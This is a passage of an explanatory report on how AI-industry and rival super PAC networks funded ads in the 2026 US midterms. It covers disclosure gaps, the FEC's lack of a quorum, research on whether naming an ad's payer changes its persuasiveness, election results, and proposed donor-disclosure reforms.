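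Established consultants tend to work for one party, so if Lead Left paid any known Republican firms, their names could have exposed the operation to voters while its donors were still secret. Lead Left also paid two new companies, one of which its own treasurer had incorporated. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported paying Bryson Gillette, LLC, a firm in Santa Barbara, California, for its Bores ads. The complaint did not cover the Public First network.

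### Messages that need no federal disclaimer

Think Big's ads carried its name, but those run by Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, did not have to name anyone under federal election law because they neither supported a candidate nor asked for contributions. They urged people to help the country "beat China" and to share their contact details. Using Google and Meta data, Transformer found that by early March the ads had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 and had 10 million to 12 million views. Leading the Future is the nonprofit's only publicly known funder.

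It also used paid influencers. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) reproduces parts of an investigation by Taylor Lorenz in Wired. The group is a hostile source, but the details come from Lorenz, who learned of the campaign when a marketing agency invited her to join it. Marketing agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video on why China's technological rise should worry Americans. In the sample script, a parent worries that China will take American jobs and get the family's personal data.

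Two influencers whose audiences are mainly interested in family life posted videos in the spring about why it is important to build AI in the United States. One of them has 412,000 Instagram followers. Both labelled the posts as advertisements but didn't tell viewers who was paying. The money came from a nonprofit affiliated with a super PAC whose largest donors invest in AI.

These posts were on topic, so their subject gave viewers some clue to who paid. Under the same rules, a nonprofit could also pay for posts on unrelated issues, which would not give viewers that clue. For example, it could pay an influencer to praise a senator's record on drug prices in the last week of a campaign, without asking anyone to vote. The post would not be express advocacy, and the electioneering rules cover only broadcast, cable and satellite ads, so it would need no federal disclaimer and probably no report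 to the FEC. There is no evidence that either AI network did this in 2026, but such payments would be hard to detect. Transformer could count Build American AI's ordinary ads because Google and Meta publish data on the political ads they sell. When an agency pays an influencer directly, the platform may have no sale to record.

### An agency without a quorum

The FEC is responsible for ruling on the complaints about Think Big, Lead Left and Alaska Headwaters, but it had too few commissioners to act on any complaint during the 2026 campaign. It needs four and has had fewer since May 1, 2025, after two Republicans resigned and President Trump fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. Another Republican left that October to run for Congress, leaving two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

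In the spring, Broussard put the FEC's backlog at 195 enforcement matters, according to NOTUS's *The FEC’s Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026). By December it had passed 300, and about a third of those matters were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. Some groups that broke the rules may therefore never be fined, even if the evidence against them is strong.

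The agency's staff kept publishing reports and asking about mistakes. On July 1, an FEC analyst asked Jobs and Democracy PAC whether it had filed some of its 48-hour reports on time. Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) replied that it acknowledged the concern and had reviewed the matter. Each AI network has therefore faced questions about its filings. Filing a spending report late is less serious than what Think Big is accused of, because it delays disclosure of an ad but doesn't hide who did the work.

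Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the Federal Election Commission in February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee approved them on a party-line vote on December 1, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7 on a list of more than 100 nominees that included both, and Greenwood thought they would probably be confirmed. Issue One, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, describes the commission's quorum as already restored in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, but it issued that statement before the vote, so the statement is not evidence that they were confirmed.

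Confirmation would give the FEC exactly four members, two from each party. Opening an investigation or imposing a penalty takes four votes, so every member would have to agree. Agreement would be hard to reach on the complaint against Think Big and American Mission, because the members who favoured a narrow rule on subcontractors in 2022 were all Republicans. Even a unanimous decision would come too late to inform people who voted in 2026.

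## Whether naming the payer changes how an ad persuades

A voter who learned before the primary that AI investors had paid for the attacks on Alex Bores still had to decide what to make of it. The courts expect voters to use such knowledge as a source cue, judging an ad partly by who paid for it. The classic evidence that voters can do this comes from a fight over car insurance.

### Why knowing the insurers' position helped voters

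In 1988, Californians voted on five competing ballot measures about insurance. Premiums were high and rising fast, and the legislature was deadlocked. The campaigns spent more than $80 million. The measures were hard to tell apart. Two promised discounts for good drivers, three limited lawyers' fees, and one of those three would also have created a "no-fault" system, in which each driver's own insurer pays after an accident.

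Lupia (1994) used an exit poll in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* to compare three groups of voters. Well-informed voters could answer detailed questions about the ballot measures and knew the insurance industry's position. Cue-only voters knew the industry's position but few of the details, and uninformed voters knew neither. On Proposition 103, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader supported, support among uninformed voters differed from support among well-informed voters by 49 percentage points, while support among cue-only voters differed by less than one point. On Proposition 101, the difference was about eight points for uninformed voters and about two for cue-only voters.

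The cue worked because the measures were about insurance. Binder, Boudreau and Kousser explain in *Shortcuts to Deliberation?* (2011) that Lupia assumed voters, as buyers of insurance, saw the industry's interests as opposed to their own. A driver who heard that insurers favoured one of these measures could easily see why they cared about it.

The industry understood the danger. It spent more than $65 million, some of it through organisations that looked like consumer groups. Binder and colleagues note that this deception influenced the voters it misled and worked against their interests.

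*The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004), a set of slides based on Lupia's book with the political scientist Mathew McCubbins, presents a formal model of when people believe a speaker. A voter must choose between two options and hears a speaker say that one is better, but isn't sure whether the speaker wants the same outcome. In the model, a speaker who shares the voter's interests tells the truth, and one with opposite interests lies.

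Let *b* be the voter's initial probability that the recommended option is better, and *c* the probability that the speaker shares the voter's interests. If the speaker certainly knows the answer, then after the recommendation the voter should believe the option is better with probability

*bc* ÷ [*bc* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)].

When the voter starts out undecided, *b* is 0.5 and the expression equals *c*. A voter who thinks the speaker is 80 percent likely to be on the same side moves from 50 percent to 80 percent, while one who puts that likelihood at 50 percent does not move. Lupia proves that a speaker can persuade only if *c* is above one half and there is some chance that the speaker knows the answer.

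In these terms, naming the payer changes *c*. Broockman and colleagues found that people tend to assume an unfamiliar group shares their views, which suggests that *c* starts above one half for a name like Think Big. Learning that an industry with opposite interests is behind the name should push *c* below one half, and the voter should then ignore the message.

The California voters went further and used the industry's position as a reason to vote the other way. The insurers' heavy spending showed what they wanted and was hard to fake. Their statements alone wouldn't have justified voting against them, because an industry that expected voters to do the opposite of what it said could misstate its position.

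Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory in a telephone survey of 1,464 people. The interviewers asked whether spending money on more prisons was a good idea, after telling most people that one of two talk show hosts, the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed it. Those people then said how much they thought the host knew about the subject and how often they agreed with him. Lupia concludes that these two perceptions give a source its influence, and that a shared ideology matters only because it affects them.

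*Reading the Fine Print* (Lesenyie 2020) points out that people who know where powerful groups stand also tend to be more interested in politics, so the insurance study's exit poll can't separate the effect of the cue from the effect of that interest. The insurance study also credited some voters with knowledge for answers they had left blank. A later rescoring without that credit found the same pattern, but weaker. Cue-only voters differed from well-informed voters by three to eight points, and uninformed voters differed from them by 11 to 36.

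In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins report an exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters in November 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. The utilities had spent almost $30 million opposing it. Interviewers asked early on whether people wanted much more renewable energy even at higher prices, and about eight minutes later asked how they had voted.

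About a quarter of the voters had voted against their own stated preference. Voters who knew the utilities' position voted much like those who knew the facts, as in 1988, but neither group matched its votes to its preferences better than people who knew nothing about the measure. Lupia had compared groups of voters with each other and had not separately measured what each voter wanted.

Some of these apparent errors may have been deliberate votes, because a supporter of renewable energy could have disliked this particular law. The results were better for other measures on California ballots that year. Binder found that voters who knew that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger supported four gambling agreements, and who felt that he represented people like them, were ten points more likely to vote in line with their preferences. Voters who knew where Planned Parenthood or the political parties stood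 on abortion and same-sex marriage were about five points more likely to do so. These were some of the best-known names in California politics, and their views on these subjects were public.

### Unknown groups compared with candidates

Unlike exit polls, experiments can isolate the effect of changing the sponsor named on an ad, because researchers choose at random who sees which version. Lesenyie (2024), in *Ads and Editorials*, reviews the experiments on "paid for by" lines and finds that ads persuade better when an unknown group sponsors them than when a candidate does.

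In a 2012 study, Christopher Weber, Johanna Dunaway and Tyler Johnson showed students and other adults an ad about two invented candidates. They changed only the sponsor named at the end, which was a candidate, the National Rifle Association (NRA) or an unknown, fictitious group called Citizens for a Safer America. The ad worked best under the fictitious group's name, and the researchers attributed this to credibility because viewers found the group a more believable source. Among people who liked the NRA, the fictitious group did about as well as the NRA. Two-thirds of the participants were women, and everyone answered the questions right after seeing the ad.

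Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov reached a similar result in the same year but explained it differently. They showed 1,500 American adults an attack ad attributed to the target's opponent, to a group called Citizens for a Better State Government, or to nobody. The ad did about the same damage to its target in all three cases. Viewers also punished the opponent for the ad, but much less when it was attributed to the group than when it was attributed to the opponent. On this account, a group's ad helps a candidate more than the candidate's own ad because the group takes the blame.

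Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky reported three further experiments in *Attacks without consequence?* (2015). Each showed people versions of an attack ad that differed only in their sponsor. Candidates did better when a party sponsored the attack on their opponent than when they sponsored it themselves, and better still when a group did.

If unknown groups gain because viewers believe them, the effect could help any ad from Think Big, including one that praises a candidate, but if they gain only by taking blame that would otherwise fall on a candidate, the effect should be limited to attacks. Most of the AI networks' ads were supportive, and a candidate who pays for an ad praising their own record has little blame to avoid. The attacks on Bores most closely match these experiments, though with nearly a dozen Democrats running, viewers might not have known which rival to blame.

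### Adding the donors' names

All the experiments so far compared one kind of sponsor with another. Think Big's critics care more about how an ad that names only the group compares with one that also names the group's donors.

Dowling and Wichowsky's *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013) tested whether disclosing an ad's funding changes its effect, using a real attack ad against Robin Carnahan, the Democratic candidate in Missouri's 2010 Senate race. American Crossroads, a super PAC founded by the Republican strategists Karl Rove and Ed Gillespie, had paid for the ad. The researchers showed it to 1,213 people, told some of them about the money behind it, and then asked everyone which candidate they supported.

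Participants who learned about the donors were more supportive of Carnahan, the candidate the ad attacked. According to the news site Raw Story's account of the study, a bare list of the top five donors and their contributions weakened the ad, but a news article naming the top donors had no apparent effect. An article saying that the group kept its donors secret weakened the ad more than the list did. Dowling and Wichowsky compared the list to nutrition labels on food, which people may be more likely to read because they are short and neutral.

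The result about news articles casts some doubt on the expectation, shared by defenders of the current rules, that journalists will tell the public who paid for an ad. It comes from one ad and an online sample, so it can't settle the question. Real coverage can also be far more vivid, and voters can see the same story many times.

In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) showed people a fictional attack ad from either a candidate or an unknown group. Some people also learned, from news reports or disclaimers in the ad, whether the group relied on small or large donors. Without donor information, the group's ad worked better than the candidate's, but disclosure made the two equally effective.

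But a group with small donors did no better than a group with large ones. If viewers were using the donors' identity to judge the message, a group funded by many small donors should have kept more of its credibility. Any information about donors may remind viewers that somebody is paying for the ad, and this alone may make them more cautious. Disclosure could then weaken an ad without teaching viewers anything about what its funders want.

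### Testing the disclaimer itself

Two years before the first AI-free...

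## Whether voters turn against candidates when AI money is named

In the experiments on sponsors, people judged an ad within minutes of seeing it. Voters in an election see competing ads, have weeks to forget what they saw and usually already lean towards one party. So even if naming a donor weakens an ad in a survey, the candidate might not lose any votes on election day. Pollsters have asked people directly about candidates with AI backing. The 2026 results can show only a correlation between that backing and how candidates did, because nobody controlled which voters knew about the money.

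### What people told pollsters

In an April 2026 survey for the news organisation Politico, Americans chose between pairs of hypothetical candidates, each backed by a campaign group. Respondents were "much less likely" to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules for AI and technology companies, according to Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). They were also more likely to support a group working to protect the environment.

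Public First, the firm that ran the survey, has the same name as the super PAC network that favours regulation, but the two appear to be otherwise unconnected. Politico describes the firm as independent. The firm is British, and *New Polling for POLITICO* (Walkden, 2026) reports that it also surveyed 2,042 UK adults in February.

Politico's matchup tested voters' reactions to the groups' aims more than to their money. Someone who wants AI companies under tight control could reject the first candidate as a likely ally of the industry without caring who paid for the ads. Gallup had already found that most Americans put AI safety ahead of speed, so the result is not surprising. It is also weak evidence of how voters would react to the candidates whom the Public First network supported. That network wants stricter rules, so its candidates would have been on the popular side of the matchup, but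 voters might have felt differently if told that its main known donor was an AI company.

The same survey suggests that few voters already knew the information given in the matchup. Only 9 percent of respondents had heard of Leading the Future, and 3 percent had heard of Fairshake, the crypto industry's network, while 48 percent had heard of the National Rifle Association. The largest group, 29 percent, wrongly named oil and gas interests as the biggest spender on the midterms.

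An October poll pointed the same way as the matchup. Voters in key states regarded AI campaign money as more toxic than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). This finding compares the reputations of the two sources, and a person can dislike both and still vote for a candidate who benefits from one of them.

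### Why a poll answer can overstate the effect

Poll respondents are all told the backer's aim but little else that a voter would know. The hypothetical candidates have no record or local reputation. In November, a Republican who disliked AI money would often have had to vote for a Democrat to act on that dislike. Respondents can also tell a pollster that they disapprove of a special interest without giving anything up.

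A 30-second ad, by contrast, spends nearly all its time on a reason to support the candidate, such as a vote on health care, and names the payer for a few seconds in words that mean nothing to most viewers.

How much support a candidate loses depends on how many voters know that AI investors are paying for the ads. As a hypothetical example, suppose a candidate's lead falls by 20 points among voters who know and stays the same among everyone else. If 9 percent of voters know, the overall lead falls by 1.8 points, and if half know, it falls by 10. The real share is probably below 9 percent, because someone who has heard of Leading the Future may not connect it with an ad from Think Big or American Mission. People who recognise the name probably also follow politics closely, and many of them will have already chosen a candidate.

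Politicians seem to understand that the penalty depends on voters knowing about the money. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat who wants AI regulation, told Politico that "Democrats' best approach is to make their spending an issue". Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, said that many people don't judge the money until they realise where it comes from.

### New York's 12th District

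Alex Bores did make the spending an issue. The two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, by Sledge's count, and by June some of their ads were about AI. In *'I got crushed'*, a Los Angeles Times article, Wieder (2026) calls the district the one big exception to the networks' habit of avoiding the subject of AI. The Leading the Future side ran an ad about the $100,000 that a super PAC belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster, had spent to support Bores in 2022. It included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" The other side ran an ad praising Bores for writing the RAISE Act to "hold big tech accountable".

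Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly. The result fits several explanations.

One possibility is that the attacks worked. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million telling Democrats that they couldn't trust Bores, and he lost. But the Public First network spent almost twice as much supporting him, which should have helped him if money decided the race. Independent evidence of the ads' effect is scarce. Earlier in the campaign, each network gave Transformer a poll that supported its own claim to be making a difference, and the results differed starkly, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*.

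Alternatively, the attacks may have helped Bores, but not enough for him to win. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Being the industry's first target brought him national coverage, and he finished ahead of better-known candidates such as George Conway, a former Republican who became a prominent critic of Trump. But a losing candidate has an obvious reason to give this account, and nobody knows where Bores would have finished without the attention.

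Voters may also have disliked the AI money on both sides. By June, Bores had more AI money behind him than any other candidate. The Public First network supported him, and a super PAC called Dream NYC spent more than $1.7 million for him. Dream NYC's two largest backers were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety. All the AI spending was for or against Bores, so voters who wanted to avoid it had a reason to choose someone else. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan points out, so they could vote for him without giving up on regulation. This is the only one of these explanations in which naming AI money directly cost a candidate votes, and it rests on a guess about what voters were thinking.

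Alternatively, AI money may have made little difference. The two campaigns may have cancelled each other out, leaving voters to choose based on experience, endorsements or local issues.

The result doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because every voter in the district faced the same campaign and there is no second district where the same candidates ran without the ads. The networks' spending was also not independent of the candidates' strength. Leading the Future targeted Bores because of the RAISE Act, and the Public First network spent most of its money late, when Bores and Lasher led the polls. The race is a poor guide to off-topic ads because some of its ads discussed AI, and because reporters covered the funding for months, which gave voters much more help in learning who paid for the ads than voters elsewhere had.

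Leading the Future kept the co-author of an AI safety law out of Congress, but the seat went to another supporter of AI safety.

In less prominent primaries, the network's candidates often won. By late May it had done better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). Its three candidates in Texas and North Carolina all won in March, and the two in Georgia on whom it spent $1.1 million also won. In Illinois, Melissa Bean won and Jesse Jackson Jr. lost. In Montana, Aaron Flint beat Al Olszewski by 30 points in a Republican primary after an American Mission campaign that Wieder puts at $877,000. Voters may not have known about the money, and some of the winners may already have been favourites, so these results don't show that voters were willing to overlook it.

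### The general election

In November, most candidates with AI money in close races lost. Sataua reports the results for Fortune, and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) adds races where the money came earlier, in a primary. The table combines both accounts for the main networks.

| Race | Position taken | Network | Spending | Outcome for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
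| South Carolina Senate | For Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future, with Building the Future | $4.8M | Lost, 46.7–51.1 |
| Montana 1st | For Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $0.59M | Lost, 45.7–51.5 |
| North Carolina 1st | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $0.51M, in the primary | Lost, 46.8–50.1 |
| Florida 25th | For Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $0.26M | Won, 51.5–46.4 |
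| Florida 25th | For Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $0.86M | Lost, 46.4–51.5 |
| Alabama 2nd | For Rhett Marques (R) | Public First | $0.96M, in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | For Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $0.27M | Won, 50.3–43.7 |
| Colorado 8th | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Public First | $0.6M | Won |

Leading the Future was on the winning side in one of four races, and Public First in two of four. Party explains these results much better than the source of the money. Both networks won when they helped a Democrat, and five of the six Republicans they supported lost. The exception, Ricketts, was running against an independent.

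Republicans lost across the country that night. Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and were on course for at least 258 House seats, according to NBC figures cited in Friedman's *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (2026). Other wealthy backers also did badly. Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races, according to Gioino's *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (2026). Voters could see whose money was behind Ramaswamy without a donor report.

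Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. The South Carolina result supports that claim, but Republicans backed by Public First's network lost in Florida and Alabama.

If AI money lost any candidate a seat, South Carolina is the most likely case. The AI industry spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election race. White's count of that spending, nearly $4.1 million, is lower than Sataua's and includes money from Graham's primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, made the spending a campaign issue and called her "Data Center Darline". Voters who heard the nickname could hardly have missed the connection to AI, whatever the ads were about.

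Andrews won by 4.4 points. If the AI money took 20 points off a candidate's lead among voters who knew about it, an invented figure, 22 percent of voters would have had to know to account for the whole margin. Andrews may have reached that many. But Republicans also lost Senate seats in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists crypto money and no AI money.

The nickname also combined a complaint about donors with one about data centres, which were unpopular in their own right. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, a report for Time, Chow (2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. Someone who voted against Graham over data centre policy might have done so even if AI investors had spent nothing.

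Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, also lost his seat despite support from an ad that was openly about AI. The ad, run by a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future, promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it.

### Whether the networks' retreat shows a price

Leading the Future spent far less in the autumn than it could have. By October 26 it had put $7.4 million into general election races, while its network still had $34 million. Its final total was about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. Sledge found that only 5 percent of direct spending by all the AI super PACs went to contested general election races.

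The observers Sledge interviewed took this as a sign that the industry had noticed it was unpopular. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The networks may have feared that exposure of their support would hurt the candidates they backed, and they had better information than outsiders because they ran their own polls. But such a fear is weaker evidence than a measured loss of votes, and the networks have not published any polling that shows one.

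The retreat could also have had causes other than exposure. Primaries suit this kind of spending because few people vote in them and voters can't choose by party label. Leading the Future wanted allies in both parties, and taking sides in the races that decide control of Congress would have angered one of them. By October, it may also have seen that Republicans in close races were likely to lose.

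White (2026) found in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that crypto and AI super PACs spent money in 105 contests whose outcome was never in doubt and in 44 competitive ones. White argues that spending on a safe seat buys or rewards loyalty and improves the super PAC's win rate. The crypto industry was already backing likely winners in 2024, so a network that spends on safe seats is not necessarily hiding from voters.

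The unspent money does rule out one explanation. Leading the Future did not avoid close races because it had run out of funds.

### Fairshake in 2024 and 2026

Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, is a better test than the AI networks because its record covers two elections. It names its donors, mainly Coinbase, Ripple Labs and Andreessen Horowitz. Its ads, like the AI networks', were mostly about subjects other than their donors' industries. In 2024, anyone could have learned from the filings or the press that crypto companies were paying for the ads.

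Crypto groups spent $132.9 million across 67 House and Senate seats that year. They spent the most, $40.1 million, to defeat the Democrat Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, in the Ohio Senate race. Brown lost, and Fairshake boasted that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", as White recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

Fairshake also claimed a 91 percent win rate for 2024, but a group that mostly backs favourites will mostly win. The figure doesn't prove that the money persuaded anyone, and Brown was running in a state that Trump carried. Still, the 2024 results suggest that disclosing donors isn't enough to make voters punish an unpopular industry. Most voters had probably never heard of Fairshake, since only 3 percent recognised its name in Politico's survey a year and a half later.

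In 2026 Brown ran again, for Ohio's other Senate seat. Crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him, over 50% more than in 2024, and he won. The industry, the target and the state were the same in both years, and the donors were public both times. But the national mood had changed, and Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, places the industry's losses in the context of "a sweeping win for Democrats". Voters may also have learned more about crypto money between the races, but the results alone can't show how much that mattered.

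In 2026, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It lost three of its four competitive general election races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

Primary candidates compete within one party, so a national swing toward either party doesn't affect the comparison. The closest case to industry money backfiring is the Democratic primary for an Illinois Senate seat, where Juliana Stratton won by nearly eight points after crypto groups spent $10.3 million trying to defeat her. La Shawn Ford in Illinois and Oliver Gilbert in Florida also won House primaries after the industry spent more than $2 million against each of them.

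White wrote at the time that it was unclear whether voters were punishing the technology industry's spending or the groups had opposed strong candidates, and now thinks November gave a clearer answer. But the November losses came mainly in contests between the parties during a Democratic landslide, so they don't explain why Democrats chose Stratton over other Democrats in March. In other competitive primaries, $30.8 million of the $48.5 million in crypto spending was on the winning side. Christian Menefee in Texas, Adrian Boafo in Maryland and Jasmine Clark in Georgia won Democratic nominations with crypto support.

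## What the proposed reforms would have shown on the 2026 ads

Voters can hold AI money against a candidate only if they find out about it. Some reformers want donors' names on the ad itself, while others want groups to report their donors sooner or more fully. Three ads from 2026 show how much the results would have differed:

- Think Big's attack on Alex Bores over Palantir's contract with ICE.
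- A Jobs and Democracy PAC ad praising a Democrat for standing up to drug companies.
- An ad by Lead Left, which used Republican-aligned money to promote left-wing candidates in Democratic primaries. It has no known connection to AI, so it serves as a comparison.

Under current law, each ad's disclaimer named only the group that paid for it. The donor amounts below come from filings up to the autumn, so under the reforms, viewers earlier in the year would have seen smaller amounts.

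### The biggest donors on screen

Representatives Marcy Kaptur of Ohio and Kevin Mullin of California introduced the Sunlight on SuperPACs Act on September 24, 2026, with five other Democrats as cosponsors. It would require a super PAC's ads to name its three biggest donors of $5,000 or more and show how much each gave, according to Kaptur's *Kaptur, Mullin Introduce the Sunlight on SuperPACs Act* (2026).

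Its effect on the AI ads depends on what happens when the biggest donor is itself a committee. The sponsors describe the list as donors to "that SuperPAC", and neither their account nor Mullin's announcement, written by Weigel (2026), in *Mullin & Kaptur Introduce the Sunlight on SuperPACs Act*, mentions tracing the money any further back. On that reading, the ad about ICE would have ended with something like this:

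*Paid for by Think Big. Top donors: Leading the Future ($24.5 million), Ron Conway ($500,000).*

Few viewers would have connected the listed donors with AI. Only 9 percent of the people in Politico's April survey had heard of Leading the Future, and Conway, a venture capitalist, is not widely known. The list would still have given curious viewers a better search term, since most press coverage used the parent group's name. The Jobs and Democracy PAC ad would have named Public First Action ($15.4 million), Public First PAC ($4 million) and one smaller donor. The two main names are no more suggestive of AI than "Leading the Future" is.

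The same rule would have worked very well on the Lead Left ad. Lead Left's only donor was Conservative Americans PAC, and a Democrat who saw that name under an ad for a left-wing candidate would have recognized a conservative funder without looking anything up. The name would also have appeared with the ad in May instead of in a report on June 20. But the people behind Lead Left could have passed the money through another committee with a blander name, and a top-three rule would give them a reason to do so next time.

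An earlier bill from the Republican Mike Gallagher and the Democrat Derek Kilmer would have required ads to name their top three donors, whether those were nonprofits, political action committees or companies, Courthouse News reported. A committee that passed a donor's money to the ad would therefore have counted as the donor itself. Ads with sound would have had to include the words "Top funders include", followed by the names.

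The DISCLOSE Act, the main Democratic bill on election transparency, takes a similar approach to on-screen disclosure. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island introduced the latest version in March with 46 cosponsors, none of them Republican (U.S. Senate, 2026). For at least six seconds, video ads would have to show the five biggest funders who gave the payer $10,000 or more over the previous 12 months, and how much each gave. Radio ads would have to name two. The payer's highest-ranking official would also have to be named and approve the message.

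The list in the U.S. Senate bill covers payments "to the person who is paying for the communication", which was Think Big for the ad about ICE. Viewers would therefore have seen Leading the Future at the top of this list too.

### Looking behind the first name

Some state and local rules go further. They do not apply to ads about House and Senate races, but Congress could copy them. Adams, in a newsletter on state disclosure laws, counts seven states that require donors' names in the disclaimers of some political ads. California's rule covers donors of $50,000 or more, and Connecticut's covers the five biggest donors in the 12 months before the election. Massachusetts also requires the top five. If those lists named only direct donors, Think Big's ad would have shown Leading the Future, as it would under the Sunlight bill.

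Washington State requires a second list when one of an ad's top five contributors is a political committee. The list names the three biggest donors to such committees, excluding donors that are themselves committees. Under this rule, the ad about ICE would have named donors such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. On the Jobs and Democracy PAC ad, the second list would have covered Public First PAC's donors and might have included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who gave that PAC $1 million in May. It would not have covered donors to Public First Action, which supplied most of the money, because that group is a nonprofit, not a political committee.

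Connecticut's reporting rules trace money further back. According to the Brennan Center's 2018 guide *Components of an Effective Disclosure Law*, spenders there had to list the contributors whose money went to independent expenditures and the five biggest donors to those contributors.

Arizona voters approved the most thorough version, Proposition 211, in 2022. According to Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting*, it requires groups to disclose the true source of their money and name their top three donors in the ad. The true source is the person or business that first earned the money, however many groups it has passed through, and the three donors named in the ad must be original sources. Donors have 21 days to opt out of having their money spent on campaign ads. A state appeals court upheld the law in 2024, and its opponents took the case to the state Supreme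 Court.

Under Arizona's rule, the ad about ICE would have named wealthy people instead of committees. But Leading the Future's first round of gifts came from four people who gave $12.5 million each, so a top-three list would have left one out. If Think Big could choose which one to omit, as the DISCLOSE Act allows for a tie in fifth place, it could have named Andreessen, Horowitz and Anna Brockman and left out her husband Greg, the president of OpenAI. Later gifts put Andreessen and Horowitz ahead and left the Brockmans tied for third. A top-five list would have included all four.

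Alaska's law shows another difficulty. It requires some groups to name their top three contributors on their ads and defines a contributor as the "true source" of the money. Stone (2026), in *APOC Staff Proposed Informal Guidance*, presents a hypothetical example for the state's campaign finance regulator. A group called Alaskans for Health receives $20,000, $10,000 and $1,000 from three individuals and $2,000 from a federal PAC. Three donors had each given the PAC $50,000. Under a literal reading of the law, the group must name these three PAC donors as its top contributors, although only $2,000 reached it through the PAC.

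The regulator's staff called this a "disjointed result". In May 2026 they proposed that groups rank contributors by what each gave directly, so the ad would name the PAC. They argued that the public can recognise and look up intermediaries such as the Sierra Club or the National Rifle Association more easily than individual donors. That may be true of the Sierra Club, but under the proposal Think Big's ads would again name "Leading the Future", which most people had never heard of.

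A proportional rule would avoid both problems. Each of the PAC's three donors supplied a third of its money, so the rule would credit each with $667 of the $2,000 and rank them below the person who gave $1,000. For Think Big, with four equal donors, the rule would attribute about $6.1 million of Leading the Future's $24.5 million to each donor, far more than Conway gave.

A proportional rule would also stop an intermediary from choosing whom to name. Unite America PAC gave $30,000 to an Alaska group and named two of its donors as the true sources. According to a document on the case from the Alaska Public Offices Commission, the state regulator, the PAC could just as easily have named only one of them, who had given it far more than $30,000. If Leading the Future had the same freedom, it could name whichever donor was least likely to remind viewers of AI.

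### What the DISCLOSE Act would have added to the reports

The DISCLOSE Act's reporting rules would trace money through intermediaries, though its on-screen list would not. Any company, union, nonprofit (other than a charity) or super PAC that spent more than $10,000 on campaign ads in a two-year cycle would have to file within 24 hours and name everyone who had given it $10,000 or more. A payment to another group would usually count as campaign spending if the payer intended it for election ads or had reason to know that the recipient would spend at least $50,000 on them. The payer would then have to name its own donors too. In this way, the bill "shuts down the use of transfers between organizations", according to Senator Whitehouse's one-page summary, *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026).

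The reforms would mainly have made Think Big disclose its funding sooner. Its first ad against Bores, in late 2025, cost nearly $120,000, well over the threshold, so the group would have had to name Leading the Future within about a day instead of on January 30. Leading the Future would also have had to name its own donors, because it had transferred money to Think Big.

The bill would have revealed much more about Jobs and Democracy PAC. Public First Action gave the PAC $15.4 million, obviously knowing it would buy election ads, so the nonprofit would have had to name its large donors. None of the other reforms now before Congress would have done this. But the bill exempts donors who say in writing that their money can't be used for elections, if the recipient complies and keeps the money in a separate account. Anthropic says it set this condition on its gifts to Public First Action. If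 the nonprofit followed that condition and kept the gifts in a separate account, its reports would have named its other large donors but not Anthropic, whose support was already public.

The exemption protects donors who did not pay for election ads, but a restricted gift can still free up a nonprofit's other money for elections. If a company's restricted $20 million covered staff and research, the nonprofit could spend $20 million of its other money on elections, and the company would not appear in the report.

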